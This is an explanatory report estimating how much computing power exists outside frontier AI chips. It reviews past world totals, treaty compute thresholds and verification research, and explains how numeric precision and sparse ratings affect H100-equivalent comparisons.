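# How much computing power the world has outside frontier AI chips

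## What is counted and why a treaty would need the count

Training an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, and many kinds of hardware can do them. The best known is the data-centre AI chip, a processor that companies such as Nvidia, Google and Huawei design for this work. Server processors, personal computers, graphics cards, game consoles, phones, older AI chips and scientific supercomputers can do the same arithmetic, but they are usually slower and use more electricity. Most counts of the world's AI computing power cover only recent data-centre AI chips and omit all other hardware, which is non-frontier compute.

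That remainder matters to a proposed international treaty that would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Inspectors would enforce the limit by monitoring AI chips, which are expensive and come from a handful of factories. The amount of unmonitored hardware would then determine how much training a government could do without using monitored chips.

### Units

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measure an amount of computation, such as all the arithmetic used to train a model. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure the speed of hardware. Comparing a stock of hardware with a training run therefore requires knowing how long the hardware runs.

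A chip's specification sheet gives its peak speed, which the chip reaches only if every arithmetic unit is busy all the time. Chips are usually compared with the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) for data centres that Nvidia began shipping in late 2022. GPUs were first used to draw images, but their ability to do many small calculations at once also suits neural networks. An H100's peak speed is about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is hardware with the same peak speed as one H100 at the same precision.

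The *AI Chip Sales* database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses this unit at 8-bit precision. Google's TPUv7 chip does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because real performance can differ from published specifications. For AI chips, the choice of precision seldom changes a chip's ratio to the H100, since halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. Many ordinary processors and older graphics cards do not follow that rule, so an H100e figure for them needs to include the precision used.

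One H100 running at half its peak 8-bit speed performs about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day and about 3 × 10²² in a year.

### Which hardware goes into the sum

The dividing line between frontier and non-frontier hardware follows the sales data. Epoch AI's counts begin in 2022 for Nvidia, in 2023 for Google and in 2024 for most other designers. Sales have grown so fast that the last two years of shipments would make up most of the total even if chips lasted for ever, so Epoch AI loses little by starting there. A frontier accelerator is a data-centre AI chip recent enough to fall within those dates. The classes outside the line are:

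- General-purpose servers, whose central processing units (CPUs) run websites, databases and company software.
- Personal computers, with their built-in graphics and the separate graphics cards that people buy for games.
- Game consoles and phones. Many recent phones also carry a neural processing unit (NPU), a block of circuitry for AI tasks.
- Older accelerators, meaning data-centre AI chips from before Epoch AI's starting dates.
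- Scientific supercomputers, except where their chips already appear in the sales counts.

The line is a convention, and it is awkward in places. Nvidia first shipped its A100 chip in June 2020, so an A100 from 2021 counts as an older accelerator, while an identical one from 2022 counts as a frontier accelerator. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the typical life of such chips at three to six years, so many of the A100s classed as older are now near the end of their service. A few products are in neither group. Epoch AI leaves out Nvidia's chips for self-driving cars and, because it lacks information, counts separate sales of the L40, a lower-grade data-centre GPU from 2023, as zero.

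The sum excludes the world's many bitcoin mining machines because their chips, called application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), are wired to do only one task. Mining consists of feeding slightly different inputs into a scrambling function called SHA-256, applied twice, until the output falls below a target. *AsicBoost* (2016) explains that all bitcoin ASICs carry out only the inner loop of that search, while an outside computer prepares the work and passes it in. The loop shuffles bits and adds whole numbers, but it does no general multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's computation. *HashCore* (2019), which proposes a currency that people could mine on ordinary processors, also notes that mining ASICs have little use outside mining.

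*Toward Thermodynamic Reservoir Computing* (2026) proposes reusing discarded mining chips by running them under abnormal conditions and using their physical behaviour as a "reservoir", a fixed system whose responses a small trained program then reads. The proposal does not extend to general-purpose computation or offer a way to train a large model. But many rigs that mined Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, held ordinary graphics cards, which should be counted with other graphics cards. The Block's *Mining 2.0* reports that since Ethereum stopped mining, firms have sought to use their idle rigs for AI.

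The count also excludes field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure after purchase, but for a weaker reason. FPGAs can do the arithmetic, but they are left out on the assumption that their combined speed is small compared with that of the world's graphics processors. That assumption is plausible but not based on a measurement. If it is wrong, the total is too low.

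### The treaty that makes the remainder matter

The most detailed draft of such a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect that AI far beyond human ability would cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out the full text article by article. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards AI this capable, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist.

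The draft sets three limits on training computation. An operation on 8-bit numbers counts in full, so using lower precision does not reduce a run's counted total. The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100s would need to reach each limit at half their peak 8-bit speed.

| Limit | Computation | Rule above the limit | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it | 7.3 days |
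| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | No further training of an existing model | 73 days |
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | No training run at all | 2 years |

Sixteen H100s is also the size at which monitoring of hardware begins. A "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100e of computing speed, or with more accelerator memory than 16 H100s have (1,280 gigabytes). Every such cluster must be kept in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Smaller groups of chips may stay where they are. Scher and colleagues chose the figure partly because few individuals own that much hardware, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and partly because a forbidden run would take two years, which is impractically long. The second reason is weaker for existing models, because by the same arithmetic an undeclared set of 16 H100s would pass the post-training limit in about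 ten weeks.

The draft's reach beyond AI chips is less clear. Its definition of AI chips covers GPUs, NPUs and other accelerators, and may include hardware made for another purpose if it can be effectively repurposed for AI. Scher and colleagues see no sharp line between AI chips and other chips, and they use a cluster's combined speed to decide whether it is covered. They list "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster. A cluster of 54 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each would also qualify, because it exceeds the memory limit. It is unclear whether CPUs count. The definition does not list them, and elsewhere in the draft, governments are to keep AI chips apart from non-AI computers, which implies that many ordinary servers fall outside the rule.

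Non-frontier compute therefore differs from uncovered compute, which is the hardware that a given treaty does not monitor. For example, this draft covers an old supercomputer, which is non-frontier hardware, but a treaty that tracked only chips in current sales counts would not cover it.

The draft's prohibitions reach consumer devices that its monitoring does not. Chips count as one cluster if they share a building, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on a task over any network. Ten thousand home computers with good graphics cards would become a covered cluster once they joined in one training run, but inspectors would have no reason to know about them before then. The draft's production controls would not help much, because they identify AI chips by features such as large high-bandwidth memory and leave member states free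 to trade non-AI chips with each other. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. They propose banning research into better training methods instead. Such methods have cut the computation needed for a given ability about threefold each year, and at that rate consumer machines would eventually become dangerous.

How much the gap matters depends on where negotiators set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international rules. Four would ban training outright above a set amount of compute: 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the remaining two. Running for a year at half of peak 8-bit speed, about 32 H100e would pass the lowest of these limits and about 32,000 the highest. A class of hardware that makes up a negligible share of the market may therefore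 still be large relative to a treaty limit. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the danger from old AI chips depends on the absolute number that are unmonitored, not just on their share of the world total.

### What verification research sets aside

Researchers who study how states could check each other's compliance have mostly focused on AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI report, proposes excluding as much hardware as possible from monitoring at the outset, to reduce costs and to spare people who pose little risk, such as owners of personal computers. Its test comes from US export controls, which identify advanced chips by total performance, performance per unit of chip area and whether the maker markets them for data centres. This test excludes most CPUs and most GPUs not meant for data centres.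 MIRI's later draft uses the size of the cluster as the test instead of the type of chip.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only activities that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months, because checks on anything smaller could intrude on consumer hardware and would need more precise methods. It also does not tie its threshold to today's leading chips, because hardware that is industrial now may be consumer hardware later.

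Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer GPUs and CPUs from their analysis and leave to further research whether such chips could be used for a violation. They conclude that inspectors could keep control of monitored chips even as the limit on computation falls, provided the rules apply only to AI accelerators and leave out legacy and general-purpose chips, which lack built-in security features. They also expect that training methods that need little communication between machines will make consumer GPUs more useful for large runs, and so make any given limit harder to enforce.

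These choices are reasonable for work on inspection, but they leave open one question about capacity and one about detection. Scher and Thiergart write that pooled gaming GPUs would pose major problems for verification if they could carry out a large run together, and they cite cryptocurrency mining as a precedent for pooling. They are reassured that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice, but that doesn't address how large a run the pooled hardware could complete.

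### The calculation

An estimate of capacity needs five quantities, which multiply:

**computation (FLOP) = devices in use × speed per device × available share × utilisation × time**

The total is the sum of separate calculations for each class of hardware. The first factor is the installed base, the number of devices still working on a state's territory. The available share is the fraction of those devices that the state could take and keep running for months. Utilisation is the hardware's sustained speed on a real workload divided by its peak speed. The times for 16 H100s in the table above use the same formula, with an available share of one and a utilisation of one half.

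| Factor | Section that supplies it |
|---|---|
| Devices in use, worldwide | "From sales figures to hardware still in use" gives the method. The sections on servers, on personal computers, consoles and phones, and on older accelerators and supercomputers give the numbers. |
| Devices in use, by country | "How the hardware is spread across countries" |
| Speed per device | The same three hardware sections, at the precision that "Numeric precision and the gap between peak and sustained speed" settles |
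| Available share | "How much of it one state could take over" |
| Utilisation | "Numeric precision and the gap between peak and sustained speed" |
| Time | "Comparison with frontier training runs" |

Because the factors are multiplied together, their errors multiply too. The time period is chosen, but the other four factors are estimates. If each estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the result could be off by as much as a factor of sixteen, though only if all four errors pushed it the same way.

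The formula also treats operations as interchangeable. A few hundred thousand phones may match a rack of H100s in peak FLOP/s, but their memory is split into small, separate pieces and they communicate over slow links. The formula accounts for these limits only through utilisation, which may be close to zero for some classes of hardware in a large training run.

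## Past estimates of the world total

Few researchers have tried to add up the computing capacity of all the world's hardware. Their totals for 2007 and later run from about 2 × 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ operations a second. Most used one of two methods. The direct method is to count the devices of each kind and multiply by their speed, the first two factors in the formula above. The indirect method is to divide the world's spending on hardware by the price of a unit of speed, then allow for how long the hardware lasts.

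### A device count that ends in 2007

The most complete count, *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011), tracked 60 technologies from 1986 to 2007. It found that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions a second in 2007, and that this capacity had grown by 58% a year since 1986. General-purpose computers are machines whose users decide what to run on them: personal computers, servers, supercomputers, game consoles, phones and pocket calculators.

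*How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) also gives a total that includes chips built for one task. These are microcontrollers in cars and microwave ovens, signal processors in modems and CD players, and the graphics processors that drive screens. With these chips, the 2007 total rises to 1.96 × 10²⁰ instructions a second. General-purpose machines supplied 3% of that, down from 41% in 1986, and graphics processors supplied most of the rest.

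The smaller figure, for general-purpose computers, is more trustworthy. Hilbert and López consider their inventory of those computers complete, but they sampled only three prominent kinds of single-purpose chip. That was enough for their aim of showing that such chips had more capacity than general-purpose computers and that the gap was growing. The larger figure therefore understates the capacity of all chips, but it overstates the capacity that could have been used to train a neural network, because it includes microcontrollers in kitchen appliances and graphics chips, most of which could do little besides draw at the time.

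For general-purpose machines, Hilbert and López split the 2007 capacity by device:

| Device | Share of installed capacity | Share weighted by hours of use |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | 66% | 52% |
| Game consoles | 25% | 20% |
| Phones and handheld organisers | 6% | 13% |
| Servers and mainframes | 3% | 11% |
| Supercomputers | 0.3% | 4% |
| Pocket calculators | 0.03% | 0% |

The last column accounts for servers and supercomputers running more hours a day than home machines. By that measure, people were using only 6–9% of the installed capacity. Real use was even lower, because a computer rarely works at full speed while someone is sitting at it. The middle column is the relevant one for a government that could run the machines day and night, and it shows personal computers and consoles holding 91% of the capacity.

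These figures are hard to compare with a training run because they count instructions rather than floating-point operations. In the second part of the article, Hilbert and López explain that they measured speed with Dhrystone 1.1, an old test program that does no floating-point arithmetic. They chose it because speeds in millions of instructions a second were the easiest to find for the 1980s and 1990s. They converted the FLOP/s ratings of graphics processors and supercomputers into the same unit. The ratio of instructions to floating-point operations varies from one processor to another, so 2 × 10²⁰ instructions a second is only loosely equivalent to 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

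The computing series stops in 2007. Hilbert, in *Information & Communication Quantity*, presents an update to 2014, but it covers only storage and communication.

### Extrapolation and the argument from cost

In February 2014, Vipul Naik compiled notes for MIRI on where the world's computation takes place. His "guesstimate" was that all the world's computers running at full capacity would together perform between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP/s. The notes include a warning that nobody has independently vetted them.

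Naik took his growth rates from Hilbert and López, who found 58% a year for general-purpose machines and 83% for single-purpose chips. Seven years of growth at 83% would multiply the 2007 total by about 70, to 1.4 × 10²². The trend therefore supports only the bottom of his range, and the notes give no derivation for the top, which is a hundred times higher. Naik also cautioned that running everything at full capacity would use a prohibitive amount of energy, and that single-purpose chips, which make up most of the total, are little use for new tasks.

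AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, rejected Naik's entire range of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP/s because the hardware would have cost too much. The cheapest computing hardware it knew of was graphics processors, at about $3 per billion FLOP/s, or $1 a year if hardware lasts three years. At that price, maintaining 10²² FLOP/s would cost $10 trillion a year, and maintaining 10²⁴ would cost $1,000 trillion. Those costs were about 13% and 1,300% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, which was about $80 trillion.

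Grace (2016), writing for AI Impacts, tripled Naik's range to allow for two more years of growth. Hardware on that scale would have been worth between 40% and 4,000% of the world's wealth.

This argument uses the cheapest hardware available, so realistic prices would imply even higher spending. The implied spending would be lower if most of the world's capacity were in large projects that pay far less than the usual price. Grace checked for such a discount in Titan, an American supercomputer, and found that it seemed no cheaper per operation than its component chips. She also applied the test to the 2007 inventory, which passed. The hardware that Hilbert and López counted would have been worth about $1 trillion at 2007 prices, or 1.5% of that year's world product. The problem therefore lies in the extrapolation from 2007, not in the inventory.

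AI Impacts then made its own estimate for the end of 2015 from spending:

1. The world spent between $300 billion and $1,500 billion on hardware in 2015.
2. At $3 per billion FLOP/s, that money would buy between 10²⁰ and 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.
3. Three years of such purchases come to between 3 × 10²⁰ and 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.
4. Spending was probably lower in the earlier years, and much hardware costs more than the cheapest kind. On the other hand, some machines last longer than three years and prices had fallen slightly. AI Impacts judged that the total should come down overall, by less than a factor of four, and widened the range to between 7.5 × 10¹⁹ and 1.5 × 10²¹.
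5. Hilbert and López had already found about 2 × 10²⁰ in 2007, and the world's stock had hardly shrunk since. AI Impacts therefore raised the lower end to 2 × 10²⁰.

The result is 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, at a cost of 0.3–1.9% of world product. The upper end is closer to a ceiling than to a likely value, because it assumes the highest spending figure and that most of the money went on the best-value chips. The lower end treats an instruction as equal to a floating-point operation and relies on a 2007 total that includes microcontrollers. The spending range is wide because the market data conflicted. Statista, a data company, forecast $1,075 billion for 2015 in one series, while another of its forecasts implied about $447 billion for 2016.

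The estimate also implies that the world's capacity grew by at most 25% a year after 2007. Over the previous two decades, general-purpose capacity had grown by 61% a year and single-purpose capacity by 86%, according to Hilbert and López's updated figures. AI Impacts did not resolve this discrepancy. Prices may have started falling more slowly, or the 2007 total may have been too high, which AI Impacts conceded was possible. The page now carries a notice that it is out of date and may have been inaccurate even for 2015.

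### Graphics processors in early 2023

The replacement, AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), is narrower. It covers graphics processors and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which are chips designed for machine learning. For each year since 2010, it multiplies the money spent on graphics processors by the speed a dollar bought at 32-bit precision and by the fraction of that year's purchases that still worked in 2023, then adds up the yearly results. Low, middle and high sets of assumptions produce the range.

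| | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market size | Exponential growth before 2017, no growth from 2022 to 2023 | Slow growth before 2017, fast growth after | No change from 2010 to 2017, exponential growth into 2023 |
| Speed per dollar | Trend for machine-learning GPUs | Trend for all GPUs | Trend for the best-value GPUs |
| Lifetime | 3 years on average | 6 years on average | Everything since 2010 still exists |
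| GPUs (FLOP/s) | 1.40 × 10²¹ | 3.95 × 10²¹ | 7.71 × 10²¹ |
| TPUs (FLOP/s) | 0.01 × 10²¹ | 0.03 × 10²¹ | 0.06 × 10²¹ |
| Total (FLOP/s) | 1.41 × 10²¹ | 3.98 × 10²¹ | 7.77 × 10²¹ |

AI Impacts based its TPU figures on a single disclosure from Google, which had said that its Oklahoma data centre held 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s of TPUs. AI Impacts scaled that number to cover the seven sites that appeared to have TPUs. Even a large error would hardly change the best guess of the world total, because TPUs make up less than 1% of it.

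The market sizes matter far more. They come from consulting firms whose full reports are behind paywalls, so AI Impacts could not check what the firms counted. A sample from one report suggests that the figures include integrated graphics, the small graphics processors built into most laptops and phones. If they cover only separate cards, the total could be much too low. AI Impacts also calls the lifetimes highly speculative.

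As a check, AI Impacts compared its total with the training of PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022. Training PaLM took 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 64 days, or about 0.01% of the estimated world capacity. AI Impacts found that plausible, but the check is weak because a total ten times smaller would have made PaLM's share 0.1%, which few people could have ruled out.

In December 2024 AI Impacts added a warning that the analysis had not distinguished typical from maximum performance and that its figures were probably peak speeds. The estimate also leaves out CPUs. AI Impacts suggests that an estimate based on the output of chip factories might cover all processors.

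### Newer totals

Since 2021 a Chinese government think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), has published world totals for servers and supercomputers. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) put the 2020 total at 4.29 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 32-bit precision. For ordinary servers, CAICT multiplies the number shipped in each of the last six years by the average speed of that year's machines, then adds up the results. It does the same for AI hardware, and bases its supercomputer figure mainly on the TOP500, a public list of the fastest machines. It excludes personal computers and phones.

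Yicai Global, a Chinese business news service, gives CAICT's later totals as 6.15 × 10²⁰ for 2021 and 9.06 × 10²⁰ for 2022. CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (2025), a "blue book" on advanced computing, gives a 2023 total of 1.40 × 10²¹, with 4.97 × 10²⁰ from ordinary servers, 8.75 × 10²⁰ from AI servers and 0.25 × 10²⁰ from supercomputers. The series is useful because CAICT publishes its formula and repeats the estimate, but the method has changed. The 2021 edition counted AI accelerator chips, while the 2025 edition counts AI servers, so part of the apparent growth may come from this change.

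The most recent figure for all computers is an informal guess by the economist Brad DeLong. In *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs* (May 2026), he suggested that the world's computers might be capable of 10²² operations a second at 8-bit precision, or about 5 million H100e. He put only 4% of that capacity (4 × 10²⁰) in supercomputers, busy clouds and well-run company data centres, and the rest in devices that sit idle most of the time.

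DeLong presents these numbers as guesses, and they fit poorly with other estimates. He cites Hilbert and López for a world total of 10¹⁷ operations a second in 2006, but their total for 2007 is about 2,000 times higher, and their figure for general-purpose machines alone is more than 60 times higher. His data-centre figure for 2026 is less than half of what CAICT found in AI servers alone in 2023, even though CAICT counted 32-bit operations, which chips generally perform more slowly than 8-bit ones. DeLong also quotes Epoch AI's finding that the capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Two years of such growth from CAICT's figure would bring AI servers to nearly 10²² FLOP/s, about his estimate for the whole world. His total is therefore probably too low, and his estimate that 96% of capacity lies outside intensively used data centres has little support.

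No full inventory for 2025 or 2026 appears to exist. CAICT's blue book mentions a report by the consultancy Roland Berger and the technology company Huawei that estimates each country's computing power across the cloud, local "edge" equipment and personal devices. The report's scope is closer to Hilbert and López's than CAICT's own count is, but it is an index for comparing countries, not a current inventory of devices.

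### Why the figures disagree

| Estimate | Date of the stock | Hardware | Unit | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert and López | 2007 | General-purpose computers | Instructions | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Hilbert and López | 2007 | The same plus three kinds of single-purpose chip | Instructions | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| Naik | 2014 | All computers | FLOP, extrapolated from instructions | 10²² to 10²⁴ |
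| AI Impacts | End of 2015 | All hardware | FLOP | 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| AI Impacts | Early 2023 | GPUs and TPUs | FLOP, mostly 32-bit | 1.41 × 10²¹ to 7.77 × 10²¹ |
| CAICT | 2023 | Servers and supercomputers | FLOP, 32-bit | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| DeLong | 2026 | All computers | 8-bit operations | 10²² |

Naik's range is the outlier because it is an extrapolation. When a quantity has been growing by more than 80% a year, a few years of slower growth are enough to put a projection off by a factor of ten or more. Without his figures, the totals for all hardware or for graphics processors rise from about 10²⁰ in 2007 to 10²² in 2026. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what each author counted and in which unit.

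Widening the scope to include three kinds of single-purpose chip multiplied the 2007 figure by about 30. The choice of unit also matters, which is easiest to see with supercomputers because estimates can start from the same TOP500 list. DeLong cites a count from The Chip Letter, a semiconductor industry newsletter, of 5.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the machines on that list in mid-2023, based on their measured speed at 64-bit precision. CAICT's figure for supercomputers in the same year is about five times higher, because it converts to 32 bits and also draws on data from manufacturers.

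The estimates can be combined where their units match. CAICT's shares imply that AI servers provided about 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 32 bits in 2022, about half of its total. AI Impacts' best guess for all graphics processors a few months later was 3.95 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. If both are roughly right, nearly nine-tenths of the world's graphics-processor capacity in early 2023 was outside AI servers, and much of it was presumably in personal computers. With AI Impacts' low figure, the share would still be about two-thirds. The two sources may have converted to 32 bits differently, so neither fraction is precise. Sales of AI chips have soared since then, which must have reduced other hardware's share of the total, though not necessarily its capacity.

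## Numeric precision and the gap between peak and sustained speed

A processor has a different peak speed for each kind of number it works on, and manufacturers usually quote the speed that suits their customers. Nvidia rates the H100 at 67 trillion operations a second on ordinary 32-bit numbers, about a thirtieth of its 8-bit speed. The choice of precision can change the H100e value of a server or phone by a factor of seven or more. Sustained speed is lower than peak speed, by an amount that depends on memory, cooling and software.

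### Number formats

An integer format spaces its values evenly. Eight bits, for example, cover the whole numbers from −128 to 127. A floating-point format works like scientific notation. Some bits hold an exponent, which sets the range of sizes, and the others hold the significant digits.

| Format | Bits | Precision and range | Hardware that makers usually rate this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | About 16 significant digits | Supercomputers |
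| FP32 | 32 | About 7 digits | CPUs and gaming GPUs |
| FP16 | 16 | About 3 digits, narrow range | AI chips |
| BF16 | 16 | 2 to 3 digits, same range as FP32 | AI chips |
| FP8 | 8 | About 1 digit | AI chips since the H100 |
| INT8 | 8 | 256 evenly spaced values | NPUs in phones and laptops |
| FP4 | 4 | 16 possible codes | The newest AI chips and gaming GPUs |

People rate machines at different precisions because they use them for different work. Rounding errors build up over the millions of steps in a physical simulation, so scientists want 64-bit numbers, which are also used in LINPACK, the test behind the public ranking of supercomputers. Games need about 32 bits to place objects on a screen. Neural networks work with much coarser numbers because each result is a sum of thousands of products whose rounding errors partly cancel. Phone NPUs mostly run trained models that developers have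 converted to 8-bit integers, so NPU makers quote trillions of operations a second (TOPS) instead of FLOP/s.

Storing numbers in fewer bits saves memory as well as time. An 8-bit number takes half the memory of a 16-bit one, according to Nvidia's technical description of the H100. Four bits alone are too few to cover a useful range, so small blocks of 4-bit numbers share a scaling factor. Nvidia's format stores an 8-bit factor for every 16 numbers, which brings the total to about 4.5 bits per number, according to *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, a set of online teaching slides.

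### Matrix units and sparse ratings

Most of the H100's advantage comes from matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. An ordinary arithmetic unit multiplies one pair of numbers at a time, or a short row of pairs. A matrix unit multiplies two small grids of numbers in one operation and uses each number several times after fetching it. Neural networks need matrix multiplication more than any other operation.

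The online reference page *peak FLOPS* derives the H100's 16-bit rating from its parts. Each matrix unit does 512 multiplications and 512 additions per clock cycle, or 1,024 FLOP. The chip has 528 such units and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second:

**528 × 1,024 × 1.83 × 10⁹ ≈ 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s**

The ordinary units on the same chip perform about 67 × 10¹² operations per second at 32 bits, a fifteenth as many. According to *peak FLOPS*, calculations of peak speed are somewhat contrived because the clock speed depends on how hot the chip gets.

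Chipmakers can double these figures on specification sheets by quoting "sparse" speed. If two of every four weights in a network are zero, the chip can skip them, and chipmakers count the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. Nvidia's sheet lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second on this basis, twice the dense figure in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*. Most large training runs use dense arithmetic, so the dense figure is the one to count.

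Sparse ratings are most misleading for gaming cards. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* page advertises "3352 AI TOPS", 1.7 times the H100's dense 8-bit speed, but Nvidia's architecture paper for the card lists that figure as its sparse 4-bit speed. The speed halves without sparsity and halves again at 8 bits, to 838 trillion operations per second, or 42% of an H100.

### Five devices at three precisions

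The table gives dense peak speeds in trillions of operations a second. The H100 and RTX 5090 figures come from Nvidia. The rest are representative values for recent machines, and a given model could easily differ by a factor of two. The server appears twice, with and without matrix units, because they change its position so much.

| Device | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | H100e at 32 bits | H100e at 16 bits | H100e at 8 bits |
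|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High-end gaming card (RTX 5090) | 105 | 210 | 838 | 1.56 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Two-socket server, no matrix units | 10 | 10 | 41 | 0.15 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| Two-socket server, matrix units | 10 | 164 | 328 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Laptop with an NPU | 4 | 8 | 40 | 0.060 | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| Flagship phone | 2 | 4 | 35 | 0.030 | 0.004 | 0.018 |

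The server has two 32-core Intel processors, a size that Nvidia uses in one of its comparisons with the H100, and runs at 2.5 billion cycles a second. Each core has two units, each handling sixteen 32-bit numbers at once. With a multiplication and an addition for each number, a core does 64 operations per cycle, and the 64 cores together do about 10 trillion a second. The server has no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic, so it is no faster with shorter floating-point numbers, but it can do four times as many operations on 8-bit integers. Intel added matrix units to its server processors in 2023, and these do 1,024 operations per cycle at 16 bits and 2,048 at 8 bits.

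Going from 32 bits to 16 makes the H100 about 15 times faster, because the work moves to its matrix units. The gaming card, laptop and phone become only twice as fast, so their value in H100e falls about sevenfold. The older server gains no speed, so its value falls fifteenfold. At 32 bits, a gaming card is faster than an H100. That comparison is accurate for some graphics work but badly misleading for training.

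The 8-bit figures for laptops and phones are a poor guide to training speed because they describe the NPU. NPU software seldom supports training, and 8-bit integers are bad at representing the very small adjustments that training makes to the weights. The 16-bit figures, which describe the graphics processor, are a better guide.

The RTX 5090's speed depends on the precision of its running sums. A matrix multiplication adds up long lists of products, and training normally keeps those sums at 32 bits so that small terms are not lost. Nvidia's gaming cards run at half speed in that mode. With 32-bit sums, the RTX 5090 does 419 trillion 8-bit floating-point operations a second, or 0.21 H100e. It also rates 0.21 H100e at 16 bits and in TF32, a mode in which the matrix units accept shortened 32-bit numbers. This makes 0.21 a better value for the card than the 0.42 implied by its integer speed.

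### The H100e rule and its limits

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) specifies that the H100e rule uses a chip's dense 8-bit speed, for either floating-point or integer numbers, and counts a chip without 8-bit arithmetic at its 16-bit speed.

That fallback compares a chip's 16-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed. In the Epoch AI records described in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), Google's TPU v3, an older accelerator, does 123 trillion operations a second, which the fallback converts to 0.062 H100e. Using 16-bit speeds for both chips would give 0.124. The lower value is fair if the H100 is doing 8-bit work, and the higher one if both chips are training at 16 bits. Estimates of the computing power of older accelerators can therefore differ by a factor of two even when they are based on the same hardware.

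Treating integers and floating-point numbers alike has the opposite effect on older gaming cards. The RTX 3090 from 2020 has no 8-bit floating-point mode but does 285 trillion integer operations a second, so it would count as 0.14 H100e under the rule. At 16 bits with 32-bit sums, it counts as 0.07 H100e. Epoch AI does not apply the rule to gaming cards.

Published speeds are sometimes uncertain even for AI chips. You et al. found 16-bit ratings from 280 to 400 trillion operations a second for versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B. They found no 8-bit rating for the newer 910C and assumed it was about twice the 16-bit rating. Counting 8-bit operations also leaves out 4-bit speed, which an H100 does not have. Nvidia rates its Blackwell Ultra chip at 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations a second, so an 8-bit count understates that chip's speed for any work that can use 4-bit numbers.

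To compare what chips deliver per dollar, Epoch AI uses "total processing performance", which multiplies speed by the number of bits. This avoids the fallback problem because the H100 scores about 15,800 at either 8 or 16 bits. A TPU v3 scores 1,968, or 12% of that. The measure still uses peak speed, and Epoch AI warns that real speed also depends on the software, the shape of the workload, and the memory and links around the chip.

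Those omissions are already large for running models. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) uses an index that compares chips on memory and communication as well as FLOP/s. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit capacity grew only 2.6-fold (Li, 2026, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

### Adding totals at different precisions

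AI Impacts' estimate of the world's computing power in early 2023 adds graphics processors' speed at 32-bit precision to TPUs' speed at 16-bit precision. AI Impacts considered the two formats similar enough to combine because BF16, the 16-bit format, covers the same range of magnitudes as FP32, but a format's range doesn't affect how fast a chip handles it. The error had little effect on the total because TPUs made up such a small part of it.

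It can do a great deal of harm in a more balanced stock. Suppose that a country has 10 million RTX 5090s and 1 million H100s:

| Method | Total (FLOP/s) | Gaming cards' share | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 32 bits | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 94% | 16.6 million |
| Both at 16 bits | 3.1 × 10²¹ | 68% | 3.1 million |
| Cards at 32 bits, H100s at 16 bits | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 51% | 2.1 or 30 million |

The mixed total has two values in H100e because it is unclear which H100 rating to divide it by, and neither value is correct for any precision.

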